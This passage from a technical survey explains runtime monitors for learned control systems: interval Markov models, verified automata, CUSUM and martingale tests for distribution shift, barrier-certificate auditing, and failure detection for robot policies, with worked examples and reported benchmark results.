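TaxiNet's monitors learned directly from labelled windows. Skurka and colleagues instead learn an interval model from simulated runs with known states, and derive the monitor from it. Each range starts almost as wide as possible, for instance from 0.01 to 0.99, and has a strength $n$, the number of past observations it counts for. If the data contain a state $N$ times, and a particular transition follows it $k$ times, the range $[l,u]$ becomes

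$$\left[\frac{nl+k}{n+N},\ \frac{nu+k}{n+N}\right].$$

More data narrow the range. The method keeps a high and a low value for the strength and uses the low one when new data contradict the current range, so that those data have more influence.

Suppose the strength is 10 and a clear vehicle begins to cross 5 times in 90 steps. The range shrinks from 0.01–0.99 to 0.051–0.149. A true probability of 0.05 would lie just outside this range, even though about five crossings would be expected at that probability. Skurka and colleagues proved that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but this does not guarantee that a range contains the true value with a finite amount of data. A learned monitor therefore has to be tested to see whether it is cautious.

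Ordinary sampling quickly narrows the ranges for common states but leaves those for rare states wide, so the team added a feedback loop. After each round of learning, the loop draws new traces and computes the lowest and highest risk that the current ranges allow for each trace. Learning stops when the average gap between the two is small enough. Otherwise, the simulator starts new runs from hidden states that the traces with wide gaps could have reached.

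The loop needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state. Its stopping rule measures only the model's precision, so a model with the wrong list of states could pass. In a robot task where the learner lacked some of the state variables, the loop produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the small airport model, the loop made little difference.

### How the learned monitors performed

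Skurka and colleagues used three kinds of model. In the evade models, one robot has to estimate its risk of colliding with another from limited sightings. The last kind is the board game snakes and ladders, which served mainly as a sanity check.

| Model | States | Transitions | Trace length | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Evade, small | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
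| Evade, large | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport A, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Airport A, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport B, large | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

The team repeated each experiment ten times and tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest models because of memory limits. It compared the interval monitor with two that learn from data without a model of the system. One was a regression that predicts risk directly from the trace, and the other combined a neural network with conformal calibration. The team trained both on as many samples as the interval learner had used.

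Except on the two largest models, the interval monitor had a lower false negative rate than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with one exception. Its false positive rate was modestly higher than the ideal monitor's. On the small airport model with all state variables, it matched the ideal monitor almost perfectly. The regression followed the ideal monitor's error rates poorly, and the conformal monitor was far less accurate.

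These results favour the interval monitor partly because its learner received the full list of states and possible transitions, which the team derived from the relevant variables and from knowledge such as the laws of motion. The conformal monitor was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for systems whose behaviour contains no randomness, and Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor results to this design.

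To test how much the list of states mattered, the team hid some of the variables from the learner. Accuracy generally fell, and the convergence guarantee no longer applied. The exception to the low false negative rates was snakes and ladders with hidden variables, where the interval monitor sometimes missed more dangers than the ideal one, though the regression missed far more.

All the monitors in the study used the trace, so the study compares ways of using history but does not show how much using history helps. Measuring that would require a monitor that uses the same model but only the latest observation, as in the right-hand column of the crossing table.

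The comparison between interval models and ordinary hidden Markov models is fairer, because both learners had the same states. On the small evade model, the ordinary monitor underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. But the team also built a model with branches that simulations rarely enter, and there the ordinary monitor gave some high-risk traces low scores because it had estimated the branches' probabilities from very few samples. The interval monitor's ranges were still wide in those branches, so its scores stayed high.

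The method failed on the models closest to a realistic airport. On the full version of Airport B, it did not finish within 12 hours. On the large Airport A, and on Airport B with some variables hidden, none of the methods learned a reasonable monitor, though the interval monitor erred on the side of caution. Skurka and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule was too lenient and that violations were too rare in the data.

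| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval model, with feedback loop | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

These times are for the large evade model, not an airport model, with traces of 12 observations. The conformal monitor ran on a graphics processor and the others on an ordinary processor. At 20 milliseconds, the interval monitor could keep up with a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, but longer traces would make it slower. The team did not try to optimise its speed.

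### Doing the probability calculations in advance

A small onboard processor may not have time for such calculations. Engineers can then do them beforehand and install only a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as observations arrive and raises an alarm in some of them. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) presents the first method that constructs such monitors and proves them correct for a known hidden Markov model.

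The running example is a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" in both other cases. After a dry segment, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to a dry road half the time, stays on ice a quarter of the time and leaves the road a quarter of the time. A car that has left the road stays off it.

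After "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 0.1. Three paths can produce "dry, icy, icy":

- the car stays on ice, with probability $0.9\times0.25=0.225$;
- it drives onto ice and then leaves the road, also with probability 0.225;
- it leaves the road immediately, with probability 0.1.

The car is off the road in the last two, so the risk is $0.325/0.55\approx0.59$, although the trace ends with the same reading as before. If the alarm threshold is 0.25 and traces have at most three readings, a correct monitor raises an alarm after two consecutive "icy" readings. It gives the same verdicts as the filter without calculating a probability.

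A learning algorithm finds such an automaton for a larger model using two kinds of query. The first is whether the risk of a particular trace is above the threshold, which a filter can answer. The second, used once the algorithm has a candidate automaton, is whether the candidate is correct for every trace up to a chosen length. A verification program either confirms this or returns a trace on which the candidate misses a danger or raises a false alarm, and the algorithm uses that trace to improve the candidate.

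Checking a candidate is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The program nevertheless verified some monitors on about $10^{22}$ traces, too many to test individually. For comparison, van der Maas and Junges also learned monitors that they checked only on random samples of up to 100,000 traces. These monitors missed dangerous traces in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

For a small airport model with 128 states and traces of up to ten observations, the verified automaton had 394 states. Its state therefore fits in 9 bits, whereas a forward filter may need to store a probability for each of the model's 128 states. Confirming that the automaton missed no dangers took about 21 minutes, and confirming that it raised no false alarms took another 8. Engineers can make the automaton two to five times smaller by using two thresholds and accepting either verdict for traces whose risk lies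 between them.

Checking longer traces quickly becomes impractical. For the icy road, whose model has only three states, extending the limit from 10 readings to 25 increased the time to check for false alarms from at most a second to about 21 minutes. The proof also covers only the model. Unlike an interval monitor, the automaton has no margin for error in the transition probabilities, so if those probabilities are wrong, it can miss real dangers.

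## Detecting a shift from many weak signals: sequential tests on a stream

The filters for the landing aircraft needed a model of the system and its sensor. For many learned systems, engineers have only recordings of normal operation. In that case, a monitor can test whether incoming data still resemble those recordings. One frame often gives only weak evidence of a change, but the evidence can add up over many frames.

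Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake from 90–100 km/h. The network had trained only on images with little or no rain. In one run with heavier rain, its distance error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped one. The simulated rain changed only the images, so braking was no harder than in training.

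### From strangeness scores to a running product

The method turns each frame into a number that measures evidence of a change:

1. A second network, trained on the same normal images, gives the frame a strangeness score. In one version the network compresses and reconstructs the image, and the score is the reconstruction error.
2. The monitor converts the score to a p-value, the share of 2,040 held-out normal images that scored at least as high. If 20 of them did, the p-value is about 0.01.
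3. It converts the p-value to a factor $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Small p-values give large factors.
4. It multiplies the factors together.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.81 cuts it to 56%. For normal frames, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average factor is

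$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.5}{\sqrt p}\,dp = 1.$$

The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays only fair games. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. This is because a gambler who plans to stop on reaching 1,000 units still has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

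An e-process is a more general version: a non-negative quantity whose expected value under normal conditions is at most 1, no matter when one chooses to stop. The same bound applies to it.

Eight frames in a row, each with a p-value of 0.04, raise the product to $2.5^8 \approx 1{,}500$. None of them would trigger a single-frame monitor that requires a p-value below 0.001.

### Fourteen frames of evidence

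Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 in safe conditions and 1 after a shift. A per-frame threshold of 3.09 gives a 0.1% false positive rate. It catches only about 2% of shifted frames, so the first alarm after a shift takes 55 frames on average. Over 1,000 independent safe frames, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$.

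If the designer knows both distributions, the best factor for a frame is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score $x$ is after the shift than before it. Its logarithm is $x - 0.5$, which averages $-0.5$ before the shift and $+0.5$ after it. For evidence of 1,000 to 1, the logarithms must sum to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so a test that starts at the shift needs about $6.9/0.5 \approx 14$ frames. The probability of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the test runs.

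To keep the false alarm probability at 0.1% over just 1,000 frames, a per-frame threshold would have to rise to 4.75. The test would then detect about one shifted frame in 11,000.

A monitor can do nearly as well here using only the distribution of normal scores. With accurate p-values and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.42 per shifted frame, so reaching the same level of evidence takes about 16 frames.

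### The cumulative sum test

In practice a shift rarely starts together with the monitor. After 1,000 safe frames, the running total in the example is about $-500$, and the monitor would need another 1,000 shifted frames just to get back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5).$$

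It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. In the following invented sequence, the shift comes after frame 5.

| Frame | Score | Plain total | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −2.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2.3 |
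| 10 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The summary state is a single number. But after every return to zero, the test can again reach the threshold by accident, so it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system stays safe. Designers therefore measure the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm. A standard approximation gives the following averages for the example, at 20 independent frames per second. The last column is for a per-frame threshold with the same average run length.

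| Threshold $h$ | Average run length | Delay, cumulative sum | Delay, per-frame threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 7 | 6 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 2 hours | 1.0 second | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 12 days | 1.5 seconds | 1.9 hours |

For the cumulative sum, raising the threshold by one unit adds two frames of delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. A higher threshold therefore makes false alarms much rarer with little extra delay, provided that the frames are independent.

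A long average run length can hide early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm on the first frame of half its runs and after 20,000 frames on the rest has an average run length of about 10,000 frames. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out this weakness and bound the probability of an alarm within the first $m$ frames. They prove that, for a long average run length $\gamma$, their method's delay approaches $\ln\gamma/D$, where $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per frame after the shift, and that no detector can do better in the limit. In the example, $D$ is 0.5, so for $\gamma = 1{,}000$ the formula gives the same 14 frames.

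The distributions of real scores are seldom known, so engineers often keep the recursion and set the threshold from data. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) did this for a wheeled robot driving off-road. A network estimated the risk that a human would soon judge it unsafe for the robot to continue. The monitor kept a cumulative sum of the amount by which this risk exceeded the site's normal level, and used a short drive at each site to set the threshold. With a target of ten false alarms per hour, it detected 85 of 142 hazards, compared with 26 for the best of nine alternatives. Kang and Seo attribute the margin to hazards that none of the navigation model's own signals reveal, so the margin reflects the learned risk score at least as much as the accumulation.

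One threshold may also suit some driving conditions better than others. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a cumulative sum test with a separate threshold for each mode of operation. This test detected shifts sooner than a single global test did, and its false alarm rate was the same or lower.

### Results in the rain

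Cai and Koutsoukos built two monitors. The first generated several reconstructions of each frame, combined their p-values into a product, and fed the logarithm of that product into a cumulative sum. The second scored each frame by its distance from a point around which normal images cluster, then multiplied factors derived from these scores over the last 5 to 20 frames.

They simulated 200 runs, 108 with normal rain and 92 with rain outside the training range. Across 12 settings, the monitors missed none of the 92 and raised false alarms in at most two of the 108. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 seconds) after the rain exceeded the training range. A car at 95 km/h covers about 26 m in one second.

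The false alarm rate is uncertain, because even zero alarms in 108 runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and the pair apparently chose the thresholds on the same runs. They also gave no results for a single-frame monitor, so the experiment does not measure how much the accumulation helped. The windowed monitor took about 2.2 milliseconds to process each frame, whatever the window's length. The monitor that generated reconstructions took 19 milliseconds with five reconstructions. With 20 it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

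In a second experiment, lines painted on the road misled a network that steered the car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. An alarm therefore means that the images are unlike the training data, but the car may still avoid a crash. *WATCH* (2025) addresses this with a modified martingale test that adapts to mild shifts and raises alarms only for harmful ones.

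### Normal frames in an abnormal order

A product of single-frame scores uses history only to add up evidence from individual frames, so no evidence accumulates if every frame looks normal by itself. This can happen when a camera gets stuck and repeats one ordinary image, or when a car skids sideways on a clear day.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) therefore scored windows of 16 frames in *CODiT*. They trained a network on normal driving to recognise whether a window had been left unchanged, played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, or reversed only in its second half. The task is impossible when the camera is stuck, because 16 identical frames look the same in any order. The network's error is the strangeness score. The monitor repeats the test with 20 randomly chosen changes and combines the 20 p-values into one.

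On stuck-camera video, two detectors that scored frames separately did poorly, including one based on the method of Cai and Koutsoukos. The window-based monitor detected both the stuck camera and skidding cars in real footage better than an earlier detector that measured motion between frames. It also did well on changes visible in a single frame. In simulated fog, it raised an alarm at the first foggy window, while the single-frame method took 33 windows on average. To detect only exact repeats, it would be much simpler to compare each image with the previous one.

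The guarantee covers only one window of a drive. Kaur and colleagues note that extending it to a sequence of windows would require a fresh calibration set for each one. Even for one window, the formula for combining the 20 p-values assumes that they are independent, but they all come from the same 16 frames. In the worst case, where all 20 are identical, a rule set for a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm on about 25% of normal windows. In the team's own test, which combined only five p-values, average false alarm rates were in line with the target, so the dependence there was apparently mild.

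### When frames are not independent

Dependence does more damage to a product that accumulates over time. In the normal example, suppose a faulty buffer delivers every image ten times. The test counts each score ten times, so a single safe score above 1.19 is enough to raise the total from zero to 6.9. About 12% of safe scores are that high, yet the test was supposed to have at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over its whole run.

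Neighbouring video frames are similar enough to cause the same problem. Cai and Koutsoukos observed that when frames are correlated in time, the product over the whole trace keeps growing even on normal input. So they limited the product to a short window and assumed that frames within it differ mainly through random noise. The window keeps the product from growing without limit, but Ville's inequality no longer bounds false alarms over the drive.

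*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how overlapping targets affect false alarms when monitoring models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series. The monitor scored each forecast against the actual values. Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their scores are closely related. In a simulation without any harmful change, a test with a 5% false-alarm limit should have raised a false alarm in at most about three of 60 runs. It did so in two or three runs when the targets were independent, but in 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

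Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scoring model was exactly right. On real data, the same spacing cut the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, although no proof covers that case. Spacing also delays detection. If driving frames resemble each other for about a second, a monitor that uses one frame per second to keep them independent needs 14 seconds to collect 14 frames, instead of 0.7 seconds at the full 20 frames per second.

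### After a long safe past

The cumulative sum test discards evidence from a safe past, but it eventually raises a false alarm. A plain martingale limits the probability of ever raising one, but every safe frame continues to affect its value. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the safe period. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that period.

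*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the delay in detecting the worked example's shift, from mean 0 to mean 1. It started from an existing test that learns how much to bet. The test bets little while nothing happens, so it loses less than a fixed bet would. Its median delay still grew from 24 frames when the shift was immediate to 216 when the shift came after 4,000 safe frames.

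Their solution is to start a new test at every frame and divide the initial unit of wealth among all the tests. Each share stays untouched until its test starts, so the test that starts just after the shift still has its full share. The shares add up to one, so the total is still a fair gamble and Ville's inequality still applies. If every new test received a full unit instead, the sum would control only the average run length.

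The drawback is that late tests start with tiny shares. With the shares that Liu and colleagues chose, a test starting after 4,000 safe frames gets about 2.5 millionths of the wealth. In the worked example, it needs another $\ln(400{,}000)/0.5 \approx 26$ frames to make up for this, for a total of about 40. Without restarts, the fixed likelihood-ratio test would need about 4,000. If the safe past were ten times as long, the method with restarts would need only about six more frames. Some increase in delay is unavoidable, since any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to become stricter as time passes.

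In their experiments, which did not assume a known shift, the restarted test detected 90% of the shifts within 72 frames when 4,000 safe frames came first. The existing test needed 245 frames to detect the same share. On real photographs, with 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones, the median delay was 51 images for the restarted test and 245 for the existing test.

This restarted test needs far more memory than a cumulative sum. Its fast exact implementation uses memory that grows with the square of the number of frames. The team timed it on up to 12,000 frames, which is ten minutes of video at 20 frames per second. A day of video at that rate has about 1.7 million frames.

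### Auditing a learned safety certificate

The tests so far check whether the inputs have changed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a safety argument still holds. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state of a system. It must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must have an expected value that does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $B$, so a system that starts at $B = 0.05$ stays safe with a probability of at least 95%.

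When a neural network learns $B$ from data, the last condition may be false in some states, or may become false when the environment changes. The monitor takes as its null hypothesis that the condition holds:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{t+1} \mid \text{the run so far}] \le B_t.$$

At each step, the test multiplies its evidence by $1 + \lambda_t(B_{t+1} - B_t)$, where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier steps. With a bet of 5, a rise in $B$ from 0.10 to 0.12 gives a factor of 1.1, and a fall to 0.08 gives 0.9. The bet never exceeds $1/B_t$, so the evidence cannot become negative. The test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. If the certificate is valid, this happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

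The guarantee holds without independent observations or a calibration set, because the null hypothesis is about the expected change given the whole run so far. It applies to each run separately, so false alarms will accumulate over many runs unless the operators divide $\alpha$ among the runs.

Betting the maximum at every step makes the evidence equal to $B_t/B_0$. If $B$ starts at 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ would have to reach 2 to trigger an alarm. Cao and colleagues instead base the bet on recent changes in $B$ and bet nothing while it is falling. They also discount older changes, because otherwise an early fall in $B$ would cancel out a later rise, and the monitor would not bet on the rise until $B$ had climbed back above its starting value.

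In simulations of 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha$ at 5%, the alarm rate for the worst starting state was 0.9% on one system with a valid certificate and zero on another. On two systems with invalid certificates, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for maximum betting. In one of the invalid cases, an added disturbance broke the certificate, and 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe, because the alarm concerns the certificate, which can fail while the system stays safe.

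The team also tested a robot arm in simulation. A learned policy carried out three household tasks while the team rotated its movement commands or pushed the arm. The arm stopped when the monitor raised an alarm, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. The alarm threshold could start low and rise, stay constant, or start high and fall, always ending at 10.

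| Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 4 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs at any setting. That is encouraging for the rising threshold, whose formal limit is weak, but 30 runs is a small sample. Stopping the arm did not help it complete more tasks, as it completed 10 of the 180 with the rising threshold and 12 without the monitor. After the team used data from additional runs to correct the commands, the arm completed 101 and left the workspace once.

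Evaluating the certificate and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step. But the certificate used 134 exact positions and velocities from the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure or estimate.

Most of the remaining failures were fast. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. The time a test needs depends on the strength of the signal as well as the threshold. For normal scores whose mean shifts by $d$, the log-likelihood ratio grows by an average of $d^2/2$ per frame. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 therefore takes about 55 frames for a shift of 0.5 but only two for a shift of 3. This makes an abrupt hazard a problem mainly when each observation gives only weak evidence of it. If a single observation gives strong evidence, a designer can run a per-frame limit alongside the accumulating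 test and divide the permitted false alarms between the two.

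## Robot arms that jitter or stall: consistency and progress over time

The safety certificate for the simulated robot arm needed exact measurements that a real robot may not have. The robot's own plans are easier to obtain. Many learned controllers, called policies, predict a series of movements at once, and a monitor can check whether each new series agrees with the previous one.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a monitor called Sentinel on this idea in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. Sentinel uses a consistency score to detect erratic failures, in which the robot keeps changing its plan and may jitter or knock things over. It uses a model that examines video to detect failures in which the robot stalls or steadily carries out the wrong movement.

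### How well successive plans agree

The robots in these tests ran diffusion policies, which start with random noise and refine it in many small steps into an action chunk, a sequence of future actions such as hand velocities. In three of the four tasks, the policy predicted 16 actions, the robot carried out the first four, and the policy then predicted 16 more. The last 12 actions of the old chunk and the first 12 of the new one therefore cover the same moments.

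Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk can be misleading, because the policy's output is partly random. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, one chunk may go left and the next right although nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples 32 or 256 chunks at each step, depending on the task, and measures the distance between the old set and the new one. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

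$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}.$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are samples from the old predictions, and $b$ and $b'$ are samples from the new predictions for the same moments. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose each plan is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and $\beta = 1$.

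| Old predictions | New predictions | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 1.96 |

A robot that settles on one side adds 0.49 once, which is normal, while one that switches sides at every step adds 1.96 each time.

Sentinel adds up the distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A running sum can reveal a disagreement that is slight at each step but persistent. It also simplifies calibration because distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and a run triggers an alarm only if its final total is above the threshold. Agia and colleagues could therefore set the threshold from the final totals of successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot. Ten runs are too few for a 5% guarantee. They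 manually removed successful runs with jitter or other unacceptable behaviour, so the guarantee covers only successful runs without such behaviour.

In the Close Box task, two simulated arms have 24 seconds to fold down three lids. When the team varied the size of the box beyond the training range, the policy still closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the camera or depth data looked raised false alarms on all of these successes, while the consistency score raised them on only 7%. Across familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined, the consistency score caught 99% of failures.

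Run length alone does not explain the 99%. Römer and colleagues found that a score accumulated from the start of a run may mainly reflect the run's length. But Agia and colleagues summed the competing scores in the same way, and one of these, based on the spread of the policy's predictions, caught only 26% of the Close Box failures.

The interval between plans also affects how many failures the score detects. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, it detected 95% of failures when the policy made a new plan every eight actions, 78% when it did so every four, and 61% every two. Not much changes in two actions, so successive plans are similar even when the policy is failing.

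### One image or a whole video

In the Cover Object task, the arms must drape a blanket over a box, and they usually fail by letting go too early. They do this smoothly, so the consistency score caught only 12% of the failures. It caught 65% of those in a set of Close Box runs where the robot mostly failed to make progress, and 44% across both tasks.

For such failures, Sentinel sends the images so far, about one per second, to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, the elapsed time, the time limit, and a question about whether the robot is failing. When an alarm from either part counted, Sentinel caught 93% of the failures, and its false positive rate rose by 7%.

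Agia and colleagues also tested the same models with only the latest image. The Close Box figures below come from the first set of runs, in which most failures were erratic.

| Task | Model | Failures caught: image | Failures caught: video | False alarms: image | False alarms: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box | GPT-4o | 100% | 77% | 100% | 9% |
| Close Box | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
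| Close Box | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 55% | 93% | 65% |
| Cover Object | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Cover Object | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Cover Object | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 79% | 18% | 16% |

On Close Box, GPT-4o with one image flagged every run as a failure, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it could tell failures from successes. With video, it correctly cleared 91% of the successes and still caught 77% of the failures. According to Agia and colleagues, the models could not determine from one image where the lids were or whether they had moved, so they classified runs as failures once the time had run out.

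This is the clearest comparison between a single image and a history, but it may partly measure how well 2024 models interpreted simulated images. A person might recognise a closed box from one picture. On Cover Object, Claude did almost as well with one image as with video, while GPT-4o misread both.

The video check was also slow. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, longer than the 13 seconds allowed for the whole Cover Object task. On Close Box, its alarms relied on video up to about 21 seconds into the run, so the answers would have arrived about 11 seconds after the time limit. The reported detection times come from recorded runs and apparently leave out this delay. Agia and colleagues argue that a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one, which is true unless stalling is itself dangerous, as when the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

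Sentinel was also tested on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. Its consistency score caught eight of ten failures, its video check caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

### Consistency on newer policies

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 600 simulated runs of one such model, π0.5, half of them failures. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Sentinel's consistency score got 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

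This may be because many of these failures were smooth. A stalled policy may produce the same plan repeatedly, and so look more consistent than one that is making progress.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in the same consistency score. The score's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared, ranged from 49% to 67% across three policies, compared with 50% for chance. The tests covered tasks both inside and outside the training set.

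But the score does not fail on every large policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel's score on π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a simulated benchmark, the score averaged 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π0.5. On real robots the order reversed in five of six tasks, including one with a drawer, where it scored 0.18 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. The chance level on this measure depends on the share of runs that fail, so figures for different policies are not strictly comparable, but these differences are large.

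Part of the problem lies in how the monitor measures consistency. Seligmann and colleagues compared only the chunks that the policy had already produced, without extra samples. They divided the disagreement by the arm's speed, because a small mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement, and then smoothed the result:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new disagreement. A single disagreement of 1 raises the score by only 0.1, and the effect then fades. If every new chunk disagrees by 1, the score passes 0.5 after seven chunks. Like Sentinel's total, this summary state is a single number, but it does not keep growing just because a run is long. On the same runs, this version scored 0.75 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.83 for X-VLA on the drawer task.

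VLA-FAIL combines this score with a second one that measures how unusual the policy's current internal features are. The second score needs no smoothing and often gives earlier but less accurate alarms. Even together, the two scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

A learned detector can also use consistency as one of several inputs. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small network the disagreement between successive chunks, the size of the commanded movements and the elapsed time. Using only the first quarter of each run on π0.5, disagreement alone achieved an area under the ROC curve between 0.62 and 0.78, which is better than chance. The full detector achieved between 0.70 and 0.83.

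The results on a real robot were much weaker. The team took a detector trained in simulation and used it on a different robot body for two new picking tasks. It judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 1 of 24 for disagreement alone. That is a large improvement, but still slightly below the 12 that coin tosses would get right on average.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) use similar signals to label training data. Their method combines disagreement and movement size into a rough failure label for each moment, trains a detector on these labels, and then asks people to correct the labels on the runs where the detector is least certain. They note that unusually small movements can mean the robot has frozen, but their formula adds movement size to the failure score. With positive weights, a frozen arm would therefore get a low score, which the human labels would have to correct.

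### Progress against the clock

A monitor can detect a smooth failure if it has an estimate of how far the task should have advanced. Bhardwaj and colleagues derive this estimate from π0.5's activations, the numbers its network computes internally while processing the current images, joint positions and instruction. They label each moment of successful runs with the fraction of the run that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a linear formula, called a probe, to predict this fraction from the activations.

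During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the fraction that should remain at that time:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold is 0.25. An arm stalls after 4 seconds, when it is exactly on schedule and 0.8 of the task remains. The estimate stays at 0.8 while the expected fraction falls by 0.05 per second, so the score reaches 0.25 at 9 seconds. For an arm that stalls on schedule, the delay is always the threshold times the average run length, here 5 seconds.

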